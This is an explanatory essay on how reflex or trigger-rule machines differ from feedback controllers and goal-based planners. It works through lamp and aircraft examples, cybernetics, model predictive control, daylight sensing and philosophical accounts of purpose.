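# Reflexes and goals in machines: when a device responds to a sensor and when it acts for a purpose

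## Two ways to build the same lamp and the same aircraft

People explain what an automatic machine does by naming either a cause (the lamp went off because the room was bright) or a purpose (the controller dimmed the lamp so that somebody at the desk would see less glare). Either explanation will do in ordinary talk, but an engineer can build a lamp that contains little more than a light sensor and a switch. An engineer can also build one that computes how much glare a person would get from each possible setting before it changes anything. Control engineers, philosophers of action, animal psychologists and theorists of artificial agents have all tried to define the line between a reflex and an action for a purpose, and they draw it in different places.

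Two uncrewed aircraft can differ in the same way. One turns away when its visibility sensor reads below a certain figure. The other plans a route around the fog to land safely. A person on the ground sees both turn at the edge of a fog bank and later land on the same runway.

A *trigger rule* is a fixed link from a kind of sensor reading to a kind of output, of the form "if the reading passes X, do Y." A *policy* is the complete mapping from what a system has observed to what it does. Every machine has a policy, however it selects its actions, and a trigger rule is a very small one. A *planner* is a system that predicts the results of several possible actions and picks one by how well its result meets a goal. A planner's *goal* is a stored description of the situations that count as success, such as an undamaged aircraft on a runway. The disciplines disagree about whether a machine can have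 a goal without storing such a description.

### Five designs

The lamp hangs over a desk beside a north-facing window. At full power it puts 500 lux on the desk (lux is the unit for light falling on a surface), roughly what people need for office work. Direct sun never comes in, so on an ordinary day only the lamp can cause a reflection on the computer screen. D stands for the daylight on the desk.

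The *trigger lamp* has a photocell that faces out of the window, where the lamp's own light cannot reach it. Engineers call a system *open loop* when its sensor does not register the effect of its output. The lamp stores one number, a threshold that the installer has matched to 500 lux of daylight on the desk. It is on and adds 500 lux when D is below 500, and it is off when D is above.

In the *feedback lamp*, the sensor points down at the desk, so it measures daylight and lamplight together. The design is *closed loop* because the sensor measures the effect of the lamp's output and the circuit adjusts that output to reduce the error. The error is the difference between the sensor's reading and a stored *set point*, the reading the circuit maintains, which here is 500 lux. The lamp can give any brightness from zero to full. Once it settles, it adds 500 − D lux, where D is the daylight on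 the desk, or nothing if D exceeds 500.

The *planning controller* has the same desk sensor, plus a camera that detects whether anyone is sitting there, a clock, and an input for messages. It can dim the lamp, lower the blinds or turn the screen. It stores a model of the room, which it uses to compute how much light would reach the desk and the person's eyes under any combination of settings. It also stores a goal, which is to minimize glare for that person while providing at least 500 lux for reading. It evaluates the combinations, carries out the best one, then compares its prediction with the new readings and corrects the model if they differ.

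In the *rule-following aircraft*, an autopilot holds the course to the airfield. When a sensor measures visibility ahead below 1,500 metres, the autopilot turns the aircraft 90 degrees right and holds that heading until the reading recovers, then resumes the course. The *planning aircraft* has the same sensor, but also receives weather reports and tracks its position and fuel. It stores a map, a model of its own flight and the goal of landing undamaged. It can turn either way, climb, wait, or land somewhere else.

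On an ordinary day this equipment makes very little difference. Before dawn D is zero, and all three lamps burn at full power. By eleven the window gives the desk 900 lux, and all three are off. A caretaker who checked only at those two times would write the same log for each lamp. In between, the lamps differ for a while. At D = 300 the trigger lamp still adds 500 lux, while the feedback lamp and the planning controller add 200. When the two aircraft meet a fog bank with clear air to the right, both turn right, pass it and land, though the planning aircraft may turn a little sooner.

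### Six changes

To pull the designs apart, somebody has to interfere with them. Six kinds of interference do the job:

1. Shield the sensor. Someone tapes over the light sensors at eleven in the morning; ice covers the visibility sensor in clear air.
2. Reverse the effect of the action. An electrician crosses the wires, so that a command to dim brightens the lamp. For the aircraft, the clear air now lies to the left, and a right turn leads deeper into the fog.
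3. Block the usual means. The lamp jams at full power. A software lock around restricted airspace rules out right turns.
4. Let the trouble come from another source. A new glass building across the street reflects sunlight onto the desk. A thunderstorm sits on the course, with good visibility in front of it.
5. Make the outcome stop mattering. The person goes home. The operators decide to ditch the aircraft at sea beyond the fog, and delete the landing from its instructions.
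6. Give notice in advance. A message arrives at noon that the reflection will reach the desk at three, and the blinds need two minutes to close. A forecast before take-off puts fog across the course.

| Change | Trigger lamp | Feedback lamp | Planning controller | Rule-following aircraft | Planning aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor shielded | Comes on in daylight | Goes to full power in daylight | Checks camera and clock; lamp stays off | Turns right and never resumes course | Checks weather reports; keeps course |
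| Effect reversed | On by day, off by night | Runs to full by day, to zero by night | Errs once, corrects its model, swaps commands | Flies deeper into fog | Turns left |
| Usual means blocked | Sends "off"; nothing follows | Sends "dim"; nothing follows | Turns the screen | Flies straight into fog | Turns left, climbs or waits |
| Trouble from another source | Stays off | Stays at zero | Lowers blinds, then raises lamp if the desk is too dark | Flies into the storm | Goes round the storm |
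| Outcome stops mattering | Switches as before | Holds 500 lux on an empty desk | All settings tie; stops adjusting | Still turns away from fog | Flies through fog |
| Notice in advance | No response | No response | Starts the blinds just before three | Turns only at the fog | Plots another course before take-off |

The planners do well here partly because their specification is generous. If the planning controller had only one sensor and nothing to check it against, it would light the room at eleven in the morning like the others. If it never corrected its model, it would never recover from the crossed wires. An engineer who knew the six changes beforehand could also give the trigger lamp an extra rule for each, with the necessary sensors and motors, and its column would then look like the planner's.

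### Reflex agents and goal-based agents

Artificial intelligence has standard terms for this contrast. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through actuators. It distinguishes the *agent function*, or policy, which maps every possible history of sensor readings to an action, from the *agent program*, the mechanism inside the agent that produces this mapping. Very different programs can implement the same function.

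The crudest program is a table that lists an output for every possible history of sensor readings. If a machine can receive n different readings, and receives T of them in its life, the table needs n + n² + … + nᵀ rows. For a photocell that registers only "bright" or "dark", ten readings require 2,046 rows. The trigger lamp needs only two, because its output depends only on the present reading. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Builders therefore look for short programs that produce good behaviour, and Russell and Norvig's textbook classifies these by how they work internally.

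A *simple reflex agent* chooses its action from the current reading alone, using *condition–action rules*. The textbook's example is an automated taxi with a rule that it brakes when the car in front brakes. A *goal-based agent* combines a model of how the world changes with a description of desirable situations, and chooses actions that lead to them. A goal-based taxi would also brake, but because its model predicts that a car showing brake lights will slow down, and braking is the only action that avoids hitting it. The goal-based taxi is easier to adapt when conditions change. If it rains, it updates its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes as a result, whereas someone would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules. Changing the destination takes one new entry in the goal-based taxi, but the reflex taxi's rules for when to turn work only for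 the old destination and must all be replaced.

The *model-based reflex agent* falls between the two. It keeps track of things its sensors do not currently show, but still chooses its actions by condition–action rules. To be goal-based, an agent must also use its model of the world to work out what would follow from its actions.

Reflexes can still be a good way to build things. One of the textbook's examples is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its program cleans the current square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other. Russell and Norvig claim that no program has a higher expected score if each clean square earns one point per time step and clean squares stay clean. Yet the program contains no representation of the score. If each move deducts a point, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

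The feedback lamp is harder to classify. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) follow the textbook's scheme and give the thermostat, which turns on the heat when the temperature falls below a set point, as a standard example of a simple reflex agent. By that standard the feedback lamp is also a reflex machine, even though its sensor detects the effects of its own actions. People who built such devices did not always describe them as reflex machines.

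### Grey Walter's tortoise

The best-known case is *Machina speculatrix*, a wheeled robot that W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built in the late 1940s. It had motors, photocells and two vacuum tubes, and it moved toward moderate light and avoided bright light. People called Walter's robots tortoises because of their shells. In *Stimulus–Response Agents*, Nilsson uses the title term for machines that have no internal state and simply react to immediate stimuli, and *Machina speculatrix* is one of his earliest examples.

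Walter (1953) explains the circuit in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*. The photocell sits on the steering column and always faces the way the single front wheel points. In the dark, the steering motor keeps turning the wheel and photocell while the driving motor runs at half speed, so the robot wanders in loops. Moderate light stops the steering motor and raises the driving motor to full speed. Bright light restarts the steering motor at half speed while the driving motor stays at full speed, and the robot swerves away. Each of the three light ranges produces one setting of the two motors, and the circuit contains no map of the room and makes no predictions.

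The result looks much more purposeful than that. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) prints operating notes that Walter wrote around 1960. When light stops the steering, the wheel usually points slightly to one side, so the robot drifts off until the light leaves the photocell. The scan then restarts and brings the wheel back closer to the right heading, and the robot closes in on the lamp through repeated corrections. Halving the distance makes the light four times as strong, and near the lamp this triggers the swerve. The robot does not stall between two equal lights, because the turning photocell always meets one of them first.

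Walter described essentially the same circuit in terms of both reflexes and goals. In 1953 he called the robot "a model of elementary reflex behaviour". In the later notes he wrote that it has a "goal" and "seeks an optimum light, not a maximum". He compared its approach to light with a thermostat, and wrote that systems of this kind tend by themselves to run into a goal or target.

The robots' performance is less certain than their fame suggests. Holland examined the long-exposure photographs, in which candles on the robots' backs trace their paths. He could easily pick out straight runs toward a light, but could not tell whether a run ended because the light grew too bright or because the photocell had lost it. He judges that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the robot's neat final run into its hutch in the surviving newsreel. The "no internal state" label is also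 not quite exact, because the circuit did not respond to light for about a second after a collision, which is a kind of memory.

### Where the difference could lie

A long enough list of rules can pass any behavioural test that its author foresaw, including the six changes, so behaviour alone may not show whether a machine acts for a purpose. Perhaps the inner workings decide, and a purpose requires a machine that compares predicted outcomes while it runs. But suppose an engineer runs the planning controller through every combination of readings, records each choice, and stores the list on a chip. The chip then holds a *precomputed policy*, which somebody worked out in advance by optimising for a goal and which the machine follows without further planning. In *Reasoning and Acting*, Poole and Mackworth distinguish computation at design time, computation by the agent before it has to act,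 and computation while it is acting. Most of the computation for the chip happens before anyone switches it on. Nilsson makes a similar point in *Agents That Plan*, where he says that designers, learning or evolution have already selected a reactive agent's actions.

Suppose a second engineer types the same list into a second chip by accident. The two chips are built and behave the same way, and differ only in where the list came from. If only one of them dims the lamp for the sake of the person at the desk, then whether a device acts for a purpose must depend partly on its history.

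The difference may also lie with the observer. Russell and Norvig call the idea of an agent a tool for analysing systems. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4, though this would teach us little about calculators. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) describes a robot insect whose wiring prioritises activities according to what its sensors detect. It runs, wanders or feeds "as if it is choosing between many goals", but it doesn't predict the effects of any of these activities. Someone who knows the wiring can explain the insect without mentioning goals, which may be hard for someone who has only watched it. When we say that a lamp dims in order to reduce glare for somebody, the purpose could be a fact about the lamp's behaviour, its inner workings, its history, or the way an observer has chosen to describe it.

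## The engineer's answer: feedback from the thing being controlled

An engineer can propose a test for purpose that doesn't depend on the machine's history. Under this test, a machine acts for a purpose if it measures the result of its own action and uses that measurement to correct what it does next. The feedback lamp passes and the trigger lamp fails, although the textbook scheme in artificial intelligence would classify both as reflex agents.

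The test grew out of weapons research during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor. The device was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project did not succeed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow developed this idea into a general theory of behaviour with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their short paper became central to the founding of cybernetics, which studied control in both machines and living things.

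### Four divisions of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify an object's behaviour by what an observer can record from outside, namely what affects the object and what it does to its surroundings. They leave its internal structure to a separate kind of study. They then divide behaviour four times.

The first division is between active behaviour, for which the object supplies the energy, and passive behaviour, for which it does not. A thrown stone and a soaring bird are both passive. All the lamps and aircraft here are active, because the light that falls on a photocell does not power the lamp.

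"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and the philosopher Richard Taylor later attacked them for it. Their defence of purpose starts from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to drink, and the muscles follow without separate commands. They also deny that every machine has a purpose. A roulette wheel is designed to have none. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its running doesn't lead to any final condition. A gun can be fired at random, so any goal belongs to the person holding it. A target-seeking torpedo, however, has its goal built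 in.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors then divide purposeful behaviour into feedback and non-feedback behaviour. In feedback behaviour, signals from the goal modify the action while it is going on. They mean *negative* feedback, in which the remaining error controls the output and keeps it from overshooting. Positive feedback adds to the input signal and does not correct the error. Their non-feedback examples are a machine set to hit a luminous object although it cannot detect light, a snake striking at a frog, and a frog striking at a fly. The animals' strikes are probably over before a nerve signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

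Finally, feedback behaviour can be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs toward where it predicts the mouse will be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it covers only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

The feedback lamp's behavior is active, purposeful, controlled by feedback and non-predictive, like the amoeba's. The trigger lamp is harder to classify. Its photocell receives no light from the desk, so no signal from the goal can correct it. It belongs with the machine that hits a light it cannot detect if an observer may still interpret it as directed at a well-lit desk, and with the clock if not.

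This difficulty comes from a tension in the paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because some signals from the goal must direct it at some time. Yet they count the frog's strike as purposeful, though nothing corrects it once it has begun. Perhaps they count the frog's earlier sight of the fly as a signal from the goal, but that sight doesn't measure an error that the action has left, so it isn't negative feedback as they define it. One could also consider a longer period, since a frog that misses can strike again with better aim, and the series then forms a loop even though no single strike does. That would not help with a machine that someone aims only once. By the end of the paper, they reserve "teleological" for behaviour that its own error controls and leave "purposeful" as a wider and looser class.

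The case for limiting purpose to devices that use feedback is strong. In older talk of purposes, a later event, such as a landing, seemed to cause an earlier one, such as a turn. A feedback controller needs only the error it measures now, so purpose no longer conflicts with ordinary causation. Anyone can also test for feedback by disturbing the controlled quantity and watching whether the output changes to oppose the disturbance.

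Feedback also partly answers the worry that a long enough list of rules can imitate a purpose. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes a car's cruise control, which senses only speed yet compensates for hills, headwinds, heavy trailers, leaking tyres and fouled spark plugs. A list of trigger rules would need a sensor and a rule for each of these, so its author would have to anticipate every disturbance, while the builder of a cruise control need not anticipate any, provided that each one affects the speed and the engine has power to spare.

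The theory also explained one way that purposeful action can fail. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correction, overshoot further the other way, and miss. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with the movements of patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely and spills the water. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

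### The dimmer in numbers

The feedback lamp over the desk settles at exactly 500 lux. A simpler kind, the *proportional* controller, shows more plainly what the loop does, because its output is just a multiple of the error. Two equations describe it:

E = D + cu

u = K(r − E)

E is the light on the desk, D the daylight there, u the power setting of the lamp, and c the number of lux that each unit of power adds. The set point is r. K is the *gain*, which fixes how strongly the controller responds to each lux of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives E = D + cK(r − E), and solving for E gives

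E = (D + cKr) / (1 + cK).

If r is 500 lux and cK is 9, daylight of 100 lux gives 460 lux on the desk, and daylight of 300 lux gives 480. The 200-lux rise in daylight raises the desk light by only 20 lux because the loop divides every change in daylight by 1 + cK, which is 10.

If the lamp ages until it gives 20% less light for the same power, cK falls to 7.2, and at D = 100 the desk gets 3,700 / 8.2, or about 451 lux. An open-loop dimmer sets the lamp from the daylight outside. Its installer tuned it to add 400 lux at D = 100 and so reach 500, but with the old lamp it adds only 320, and the desk gets 420. Neither controller measures the lamp's age. The feedback controller loses only 9 lux because it sends the lamp more power as the error grows from 40 to 49.

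*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a Pearson textbook, works through a similar calculation for a car. With the throttle fixed for 65 miles per hour on a level road, the car slows to 60 on a 1% slope. With feedback and a combined gain of 100, it slows by about a twentieth of a mile per hour on the same slope.

However, this kind of feedback leaves an error. The dimmer never quite reaches 500 lux, because the formula would set the lamp's power to zero if E equalled r. An engineer can shrink the shortfall by raising the gain. With cK at 99 and daylight of 100 lux, the light reaches 496 lux. Alternatively, the controller can keep raising the power until there is no shortfall. Engineers call this *integral control*, and the feedback lamp uses it to reach exactly 500 lux. With the aged lamp at D = 100, it would still reach 500 lux, but only at full power.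 At night it could reach only 400 lux.

High gain has a drawback when there is a delay in the loop. Suppose the proportional dimmer reads the desk once a second and sets the lamp for the next second. With cK at 9, a reading 10 lux below the settled level leads to one 90 lux above it, and the lamp soon jumps between its limits. If the controller moves the lamp only a twentieth of the way toward the calculated setting each second, any deviation halves each time. The nineteenth-century astronomer George Airy met the problem when he used a governor, a feedback device that holds a shaft's speed steady, to turn a telescope against the earth's rotation. He wrote that the machine "became perfectly wild". Åström (2020) lists a second drawback in *Feedback Fundamentals*, that feedback carries measurement noise into the system.

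### One photocell in two positions

The same components can form an open or a closed loop. The trigger lamp's loop closes if we move its photocell from the window and point it at the desk, because the photocell then registers the lamp's own light as well as daylight. If the threshold is still 500 lux and daylight on the desk is 100 lux, the photocell registers 600 lux when the lamp is on, so the lamp goes off. The photocell then registers 100 lux, and the lamp comes on again. The lamp will flicker in this way until daylight alone reaches 500 lux.

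The Lighting Research Center's *Photosensors* (2007), a report from a university laboratory, describes the same fault in a lamp that adds 400 lux and oscillates whenever daylight is between 100 and 500 lux. A time delay only slows the flicker. To stop it, the light level that turns the lamp off must be higher than the level that turns it on by at least the amount of light the lamp adds. This lamp should therefore come on below 500 lux and go off only above 900.

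*Photosensor System Settings Table*, a manual page for the lighting-design program SPOT, likewise requires a gap larger than the signal that the controlled lamps alone produce at the sensor, and the program warns the user if the gap is too small. A patent by Pezzolo (1986), *Anti-flicker circuit for automatic turn-on of nightlight*, adds a second photocell to a nightlight to create such a gap. Intermatic, a maker of photocontrols, recommends pointing the device at daylight and away from the lamp it switches, which removes the feedback loop. A switch that faces outdoors still needs some gap because clouds and moving branches make the daylight vary, but the Lighting Research Center puts the gap at only 10 to 25% of the threshold.

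The desk lamp adds 500 lux, so it needs to switch on below 500 and off above 1,000. In the morning it stays on until daylight reaches 500 and the total reaches 1,000, and in the afternoon it comes back on when daylight drops below 500. The gap between the two thresholds offsets the lamp's own light, so on an ordinary day it keeps the same schedule as the trigger lamp at the window. The two differ when someone draws the blinds, because the photocell over the desk then turns its lamp on and the one outside the blinds does not.

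Turning a sensor round can also convert a feedback lamp into a trigger lamp. An integral dimmer keeps raising the power while its reading is below the set point and keeps lowering it while the reading is above. If the lamp's own light never reaches the sensor, these changes don't affect the reading, so the lamp goes to full power or all the way down. The Lighting Research Center notes that such a dimmer, run open loop, behaves as a high/low switch.

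Whether there is a loop depends on the room as well as the controller, and a person on a stepladder can make or break one by turning the photocell. This makes it hard to locate a purpose inside the machine. The flickering lamp responds to its error, switching off when the desk is too bright and on when it is too dark, so Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would presumably class it with the patient who spills the water, as having a purpose but failing at it. By their narrow definition, the lamp at the window has no purpose, even though it lights the desk without any trouble.

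### Daylight sensors in buildings

People who light offices choose between open and closed loops on practical grounds. An open-loop sensor is easier to set up and more predictable, but it responds only to outdoor light. If someone closes the blinds, the lamp stays dim, and a sensor on the roof may register strong summer sun that an overhang keeps out of the rooms below. The Lighting Research Center recommends open loops for places with plenty of daylight, such as atriums, or for rooms where indoor light closely follows the light outside. Closed loops suit rooms that need a more exact light level. They compensate for blinds, and at least partly for ageing lamps, but they are harder to adjust and can oscillate.

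A closed loop also depends on how well its sensor measures what the loop is meant to control. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor warns that white paper moving on and off a dark desk can make the lights change too often. Mounting the sensor on the ceiling causes a more serious fault, because the ratio of light on the desk to light on the ceiling is different for lamps and windows. The Lighting Research Center gives the example of a room where the desk gets ten times as much light as the ceiling at night, but only twice as much when daylight is the only source.

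The consequences are easy to calculate. At night, 500 lux of lamplight on the desk puts 50 lux on the ceiling, and an integral dimmer will try to keep the ceiling there. If 60 lux of daylight now falls on the desk, 30 lux falls on the ceiling, and the dimmer cuts the lamp until it supplies only the other 20. The desk then has 200 lux of lamplight and 60 of daylight, 260 in all. When daylight reaches 100 lux the lamp goes out. The sensor's reading has been perfect throughout. (William Powers, an engineer who applied control theory to psychology, held that people and animals, too, act to control their perceptions.)

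Rubinstein, Ward and Verderber, in *Improving the Performance of Photo-Electrically Controlled Lighting Systems*, measured this with a scale model under real skies. Integral dimmers supplied too little light with every ceiling sensor the researchers used. A closed-loop proportional dimmer met the target under virtually all the conditions they tested, as long as its ceiling sensor was shielded from direct window light. This dimmer raises its set point as the sensor reading rises, to allow for the extra daylight on the ceiling.

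*Dual-Loop Photosensor Control Systems*, by Koyle and Papamichael, describes a system that combines both kinds of sensor for large shops with skylights. The California Lighting Technology Center, which developed the system, says it can tell a change in daylight from a change in the space. The open-loop sensor makes this possible because a cloud affects both sensors' readings, while a new stack of white boxes affects only the reading from the sensor that faces the room.

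### Correcting an error before it happens

A feedback controller acts only after something has gone wrong. Strix's *Ashby Ch 12*, a set of notes on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, gives the example of the body at high altitude, where the mechanism that compensates for a lack of oxygen reacts to the shortage in the tissues and not to the climb that caused it. The Pearson textbook compares simple feedback to driving in fog so thick that the driver can see only the road immediately in front of the car.

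The planning aircraft turns before there is any error to correct. It is on course, in clear air, and undamaged. If the goal is to land undamaged, the error stays at zero until the crash, when it is too late to correct. A defender of feedback can reply that the designer should measure something else, such as visibility ahead, so that an error appears while there is still time to act, as the rule-following aircraft does with its 1,500-metre threshold. But then the designer must work out in advance that poor visibility leads to crashes, and the machine responds only to the poor visibility.

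*Feedforward* means measuring a disturbance and correcting for it before it changes the controlled quantity. A disturbance is an outside influence that would change that quantity if the machine did nothing. In a power station, for instance, operators know the daily cycle of electricity demand, so the boiler's controller can receive a signal to prepare to produce more steam before demand rises.

The open-loop dimmer is also a feedforward device. It measures the daylight, which is the disturbance, and adds 500 lux minus that amount. An engineer can also add the feedback correction to the feedforward setting. The table compares the three arrangements, using the earlier gain of 9. In the last column, someone has drawn the blinds, so the desk gets 50 lux of daylight while the outdoor sensor still reads 300.

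| Dimmer | New lamp, 100 lux of daylight | Aged lamp, 100 lux of daylight | New lamp, blinds drawn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feedforward only | 500 lux | 420 lux | 250 lux |
| Feedback only | 460 lux | 451 lux | 455 lux |
| Both | 500 lux | 490 lux | 475 lux |

Feedforward is exact when the designer's assumptions hold and poor when they fail. With this controller, feedback always leaves some error, but neither unexpected change makes the error much larger. Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, gives uncertainty as the reason for using feedback at all. If an engineer knew the lamp and the room perfectly, and nothing unexpected happened, the desk sensor would add nothing.

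### Model predictive control

*Model predictive control* combines prediction and feedback. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), engineers need it because working out the best response to every situation over an unlimited future is usually intractable. The controller instead repeatedly solves a shorter problem.

1. It measures the present state. For the planning aircraft this includes position, speed and fuel.
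2. It uses a model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead. In symbols, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ): the next state depends on the present state x and the action u. The number of steps it looks ahead is the *horizon*.
3. It gives the sequence a *cost*, a number that grows with whatever the designer wants to avoid. The cost usually adds up over the steps and may include an extra term for the state in which the plan ends. Constraints exclude some sequences entirely, such as any that would empty the fuel tank.
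4. It finds the sequence with the lowest cost and carries out only the first action.
5. It measures again, moves the horizon forward by one step, and repeats the calculation.

*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model via Data-Driven Forecasting* (2023) compares this to chess, where a player may plan many moves ahead but can make only one before the opponent replies, and the reply may call for a new plan. *Insights from the application of nonlinear model predictive control to a cart-pendulum* (2025) recommends that the controller start its search for a new plan from the previous one, with the first action removed and the last repeated.

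The calculation can take fog into account before the aircraft reaches it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the cost and the constraints can include advance information about obstacles. Suppose the airfield is 20 minutes away on the direct course, and a fog bank begins eight minutes ahead and takes three minutes to cross. The cost is one point for each minute of flight, plus 100 for each minute in fog. The direct course has a cost of 320. Going around the fog takes 26 minutes to the right or 22 to the left, for costs of 26 and 22, so the aircraft flies the first minute of the left-hand route. If a new weather report then shows the bank drifting left, the left-hand route might take 30 more minutes and the right-hand route 26. The next calculation would then pick the right-hand route, even though the aircraft's visibility sensor had not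 yet registered any fog.

The shorter the aircraft's horizon, the more it resembles the rule-following aircraft. If the aircraft plans only five minutes ahead, no candidate route reaches the fog, and the direct course ranks best because it ends nearest the airfield. The aircraft then flies straight on for about three more minutes before the fog affects its plans.

The planning controller can fail if its horizon is too short. The reflection will reach the desk at three o'clock, and the blinds take two minutes to close. With a ten-minute horizon, the plan at 2:50 already includes closing the blinds, but its first action is to wait. At 2:58 the first action is to start the motor. With a one-minute horizon, the controller would never lower the blinds, even with glare already on the screen, because half-closed blinds do no good and the benefit always comes after the plan ends. A trigger rule that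 lowered the blinds whenever glare appeared would do better than this one-minute controller.

Model predictive control already runs some heating and cooling systems. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a study of home systems, describes a controller that plans using forecasts of disturbances and balances energy cost against comfort. Because the controller recomputes its plan at every step, it can also respond to disturbances the forecast missed and to errors in its model.

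The repeated measurement makes this a closed-loop method. *Model Predictive Control*, a chapter from a tutorial on control theory, points out that a system can save effort by carrying out several planned actions before it measures again. Between measurements, it runs on feedforward. A planner can therefore be more or less closed-loop, depending on how often it measures.

### Feedback or prediction?

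An engineer can use feedback to distinguish the first two lamps from each other, but not the two aircraft, because both autopilots use feedback to hold a heading. Even the rule-following aircraft's response to fog contains a crude feedback loop, because the turn changes the visibility reading and the aircraft keeps its new heading until the reading recovers. But it always turns right, whereas the planning aircraft calculates where each turn would lead.

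A machine can act early without having made such a calculation. The feedforward dimmer acts before the desk gets too dark or too bright, but it only converts one reading into one setting, like a trigger rule with many steps. A timer that starts the blinds at 2:58 every day also acts in advance. In both cases, a person made the prediction and built the result into the machine.

Feedback and prediction may also be hard to separate. Conant and Ashby asked whether regulating a system requires making a model of it. Even the proportional dimmer depends on the fact that more power means more light in the room, which its designer built into the sign of K. If an electrician crosses the wires, c becomes negative and the dimmer increases the error instead of reducing it. But the dimmer does not use this relation between power and light to compare possible actions, so it could not determine that turning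 the screen would be better than dimming the lamp.

The 1943 classification treats prediction as something that a feedback system may or may not add. This works for the cat, which keeps watching the mouse as it runs, and for a planning aircraft with working instruments. But suppose the aircraft plots a route round the fog before take-off, and every sensor that could measure its progress fails as it leaves the runway. It then flies the stored route by the clock. The aircraft chose that route by comparing predicted landings, but it can no longer correct its course, so Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have to put it with the striking snake, in a class that they did not divide into predictive and non-predictive behaviour.

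## Why returning to a steady state is not enough

The blind aircraft is hard to place in the 1943 classification, but Richard Taylor's complaint was that the scheme lets in too much.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to how Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a still object then "behaves" whenever the things around it move, as a desk would when someone walks past. He also noticed that their definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which they never explain. Taylor took it in its ordinary sense of any mutual relation, so that a lorry that rolls away with its engine running and stops against a wall would have reached a goal. He thought it hard to say which outcome is the goal of an inanimate thing without implicitly relying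 on a human purpose.

Another difficulty is that the thing sought may not exist. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this difficulty to the philosopher Ralph Perry, who in 1918 gave the example of someone hunting for a pin. The hunter isn't responding to any particular pin and can keep looking when there is no pin in the room. The planning aircraft could similarly fly toward a runway that a flood has just washed away, with no signal from the runway to guide it.

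### The car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), remarking that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. In their best example, which *The Things We Do* reprints at the head of its chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver, and evidently expect the answer "none". Nahas reports that they held that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it.

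This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a conscious driver could make a car behave like that. But we are told the car's purpose at the start, so the example doesn't show how an observer would discover it. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet might follow the same path until the last few metres. If the man climbs over a wall before then, an observer can't tell from a record of the car's movements which purpose it had, and would have to ask the driver or examine the controls.

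In 1943, Rosenblueth and Wiener held that only active behaviour could be purposeful. According to Nahas, they later accepted that passive behaviour could be purposeful too, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This weakened their account, because few people would say that a compass needle acts for a purpose, even though it swings back to north after every knock.

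They complained, fairly, that Taylor had offered no account of purpose of his own. He then gave one in terms of belief and desire, using both words broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor would say the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. None of the three lamps has beliefs or desires in any obvious sense, so this account would probably exclude them all. Philosophers who wanted to allow for purposes in machines and simple organisms needed a stricter test of behaviour.

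### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version of such a test. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the two alternatives that Nagel rejected. The first is that goals require intentions, which would mean that neither a tadpole's growth into a frog nor anything a machine does has a goal. The second is that goals require only an internal program. The knee jerk would then have a goal, and Nagel thought it clearly does not. He also objected that nobody can see the program when judging whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha finds this objection weak, because the way people recognise a goal-directed process need not be what makes it goal-directed.

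In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau (1992) sets out Nagel's two marks of goal-directed behaviour. A system is *persistent* if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour to changes that could keep it from the goal state. It is *plastic* if it can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. Nagel's example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. After the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

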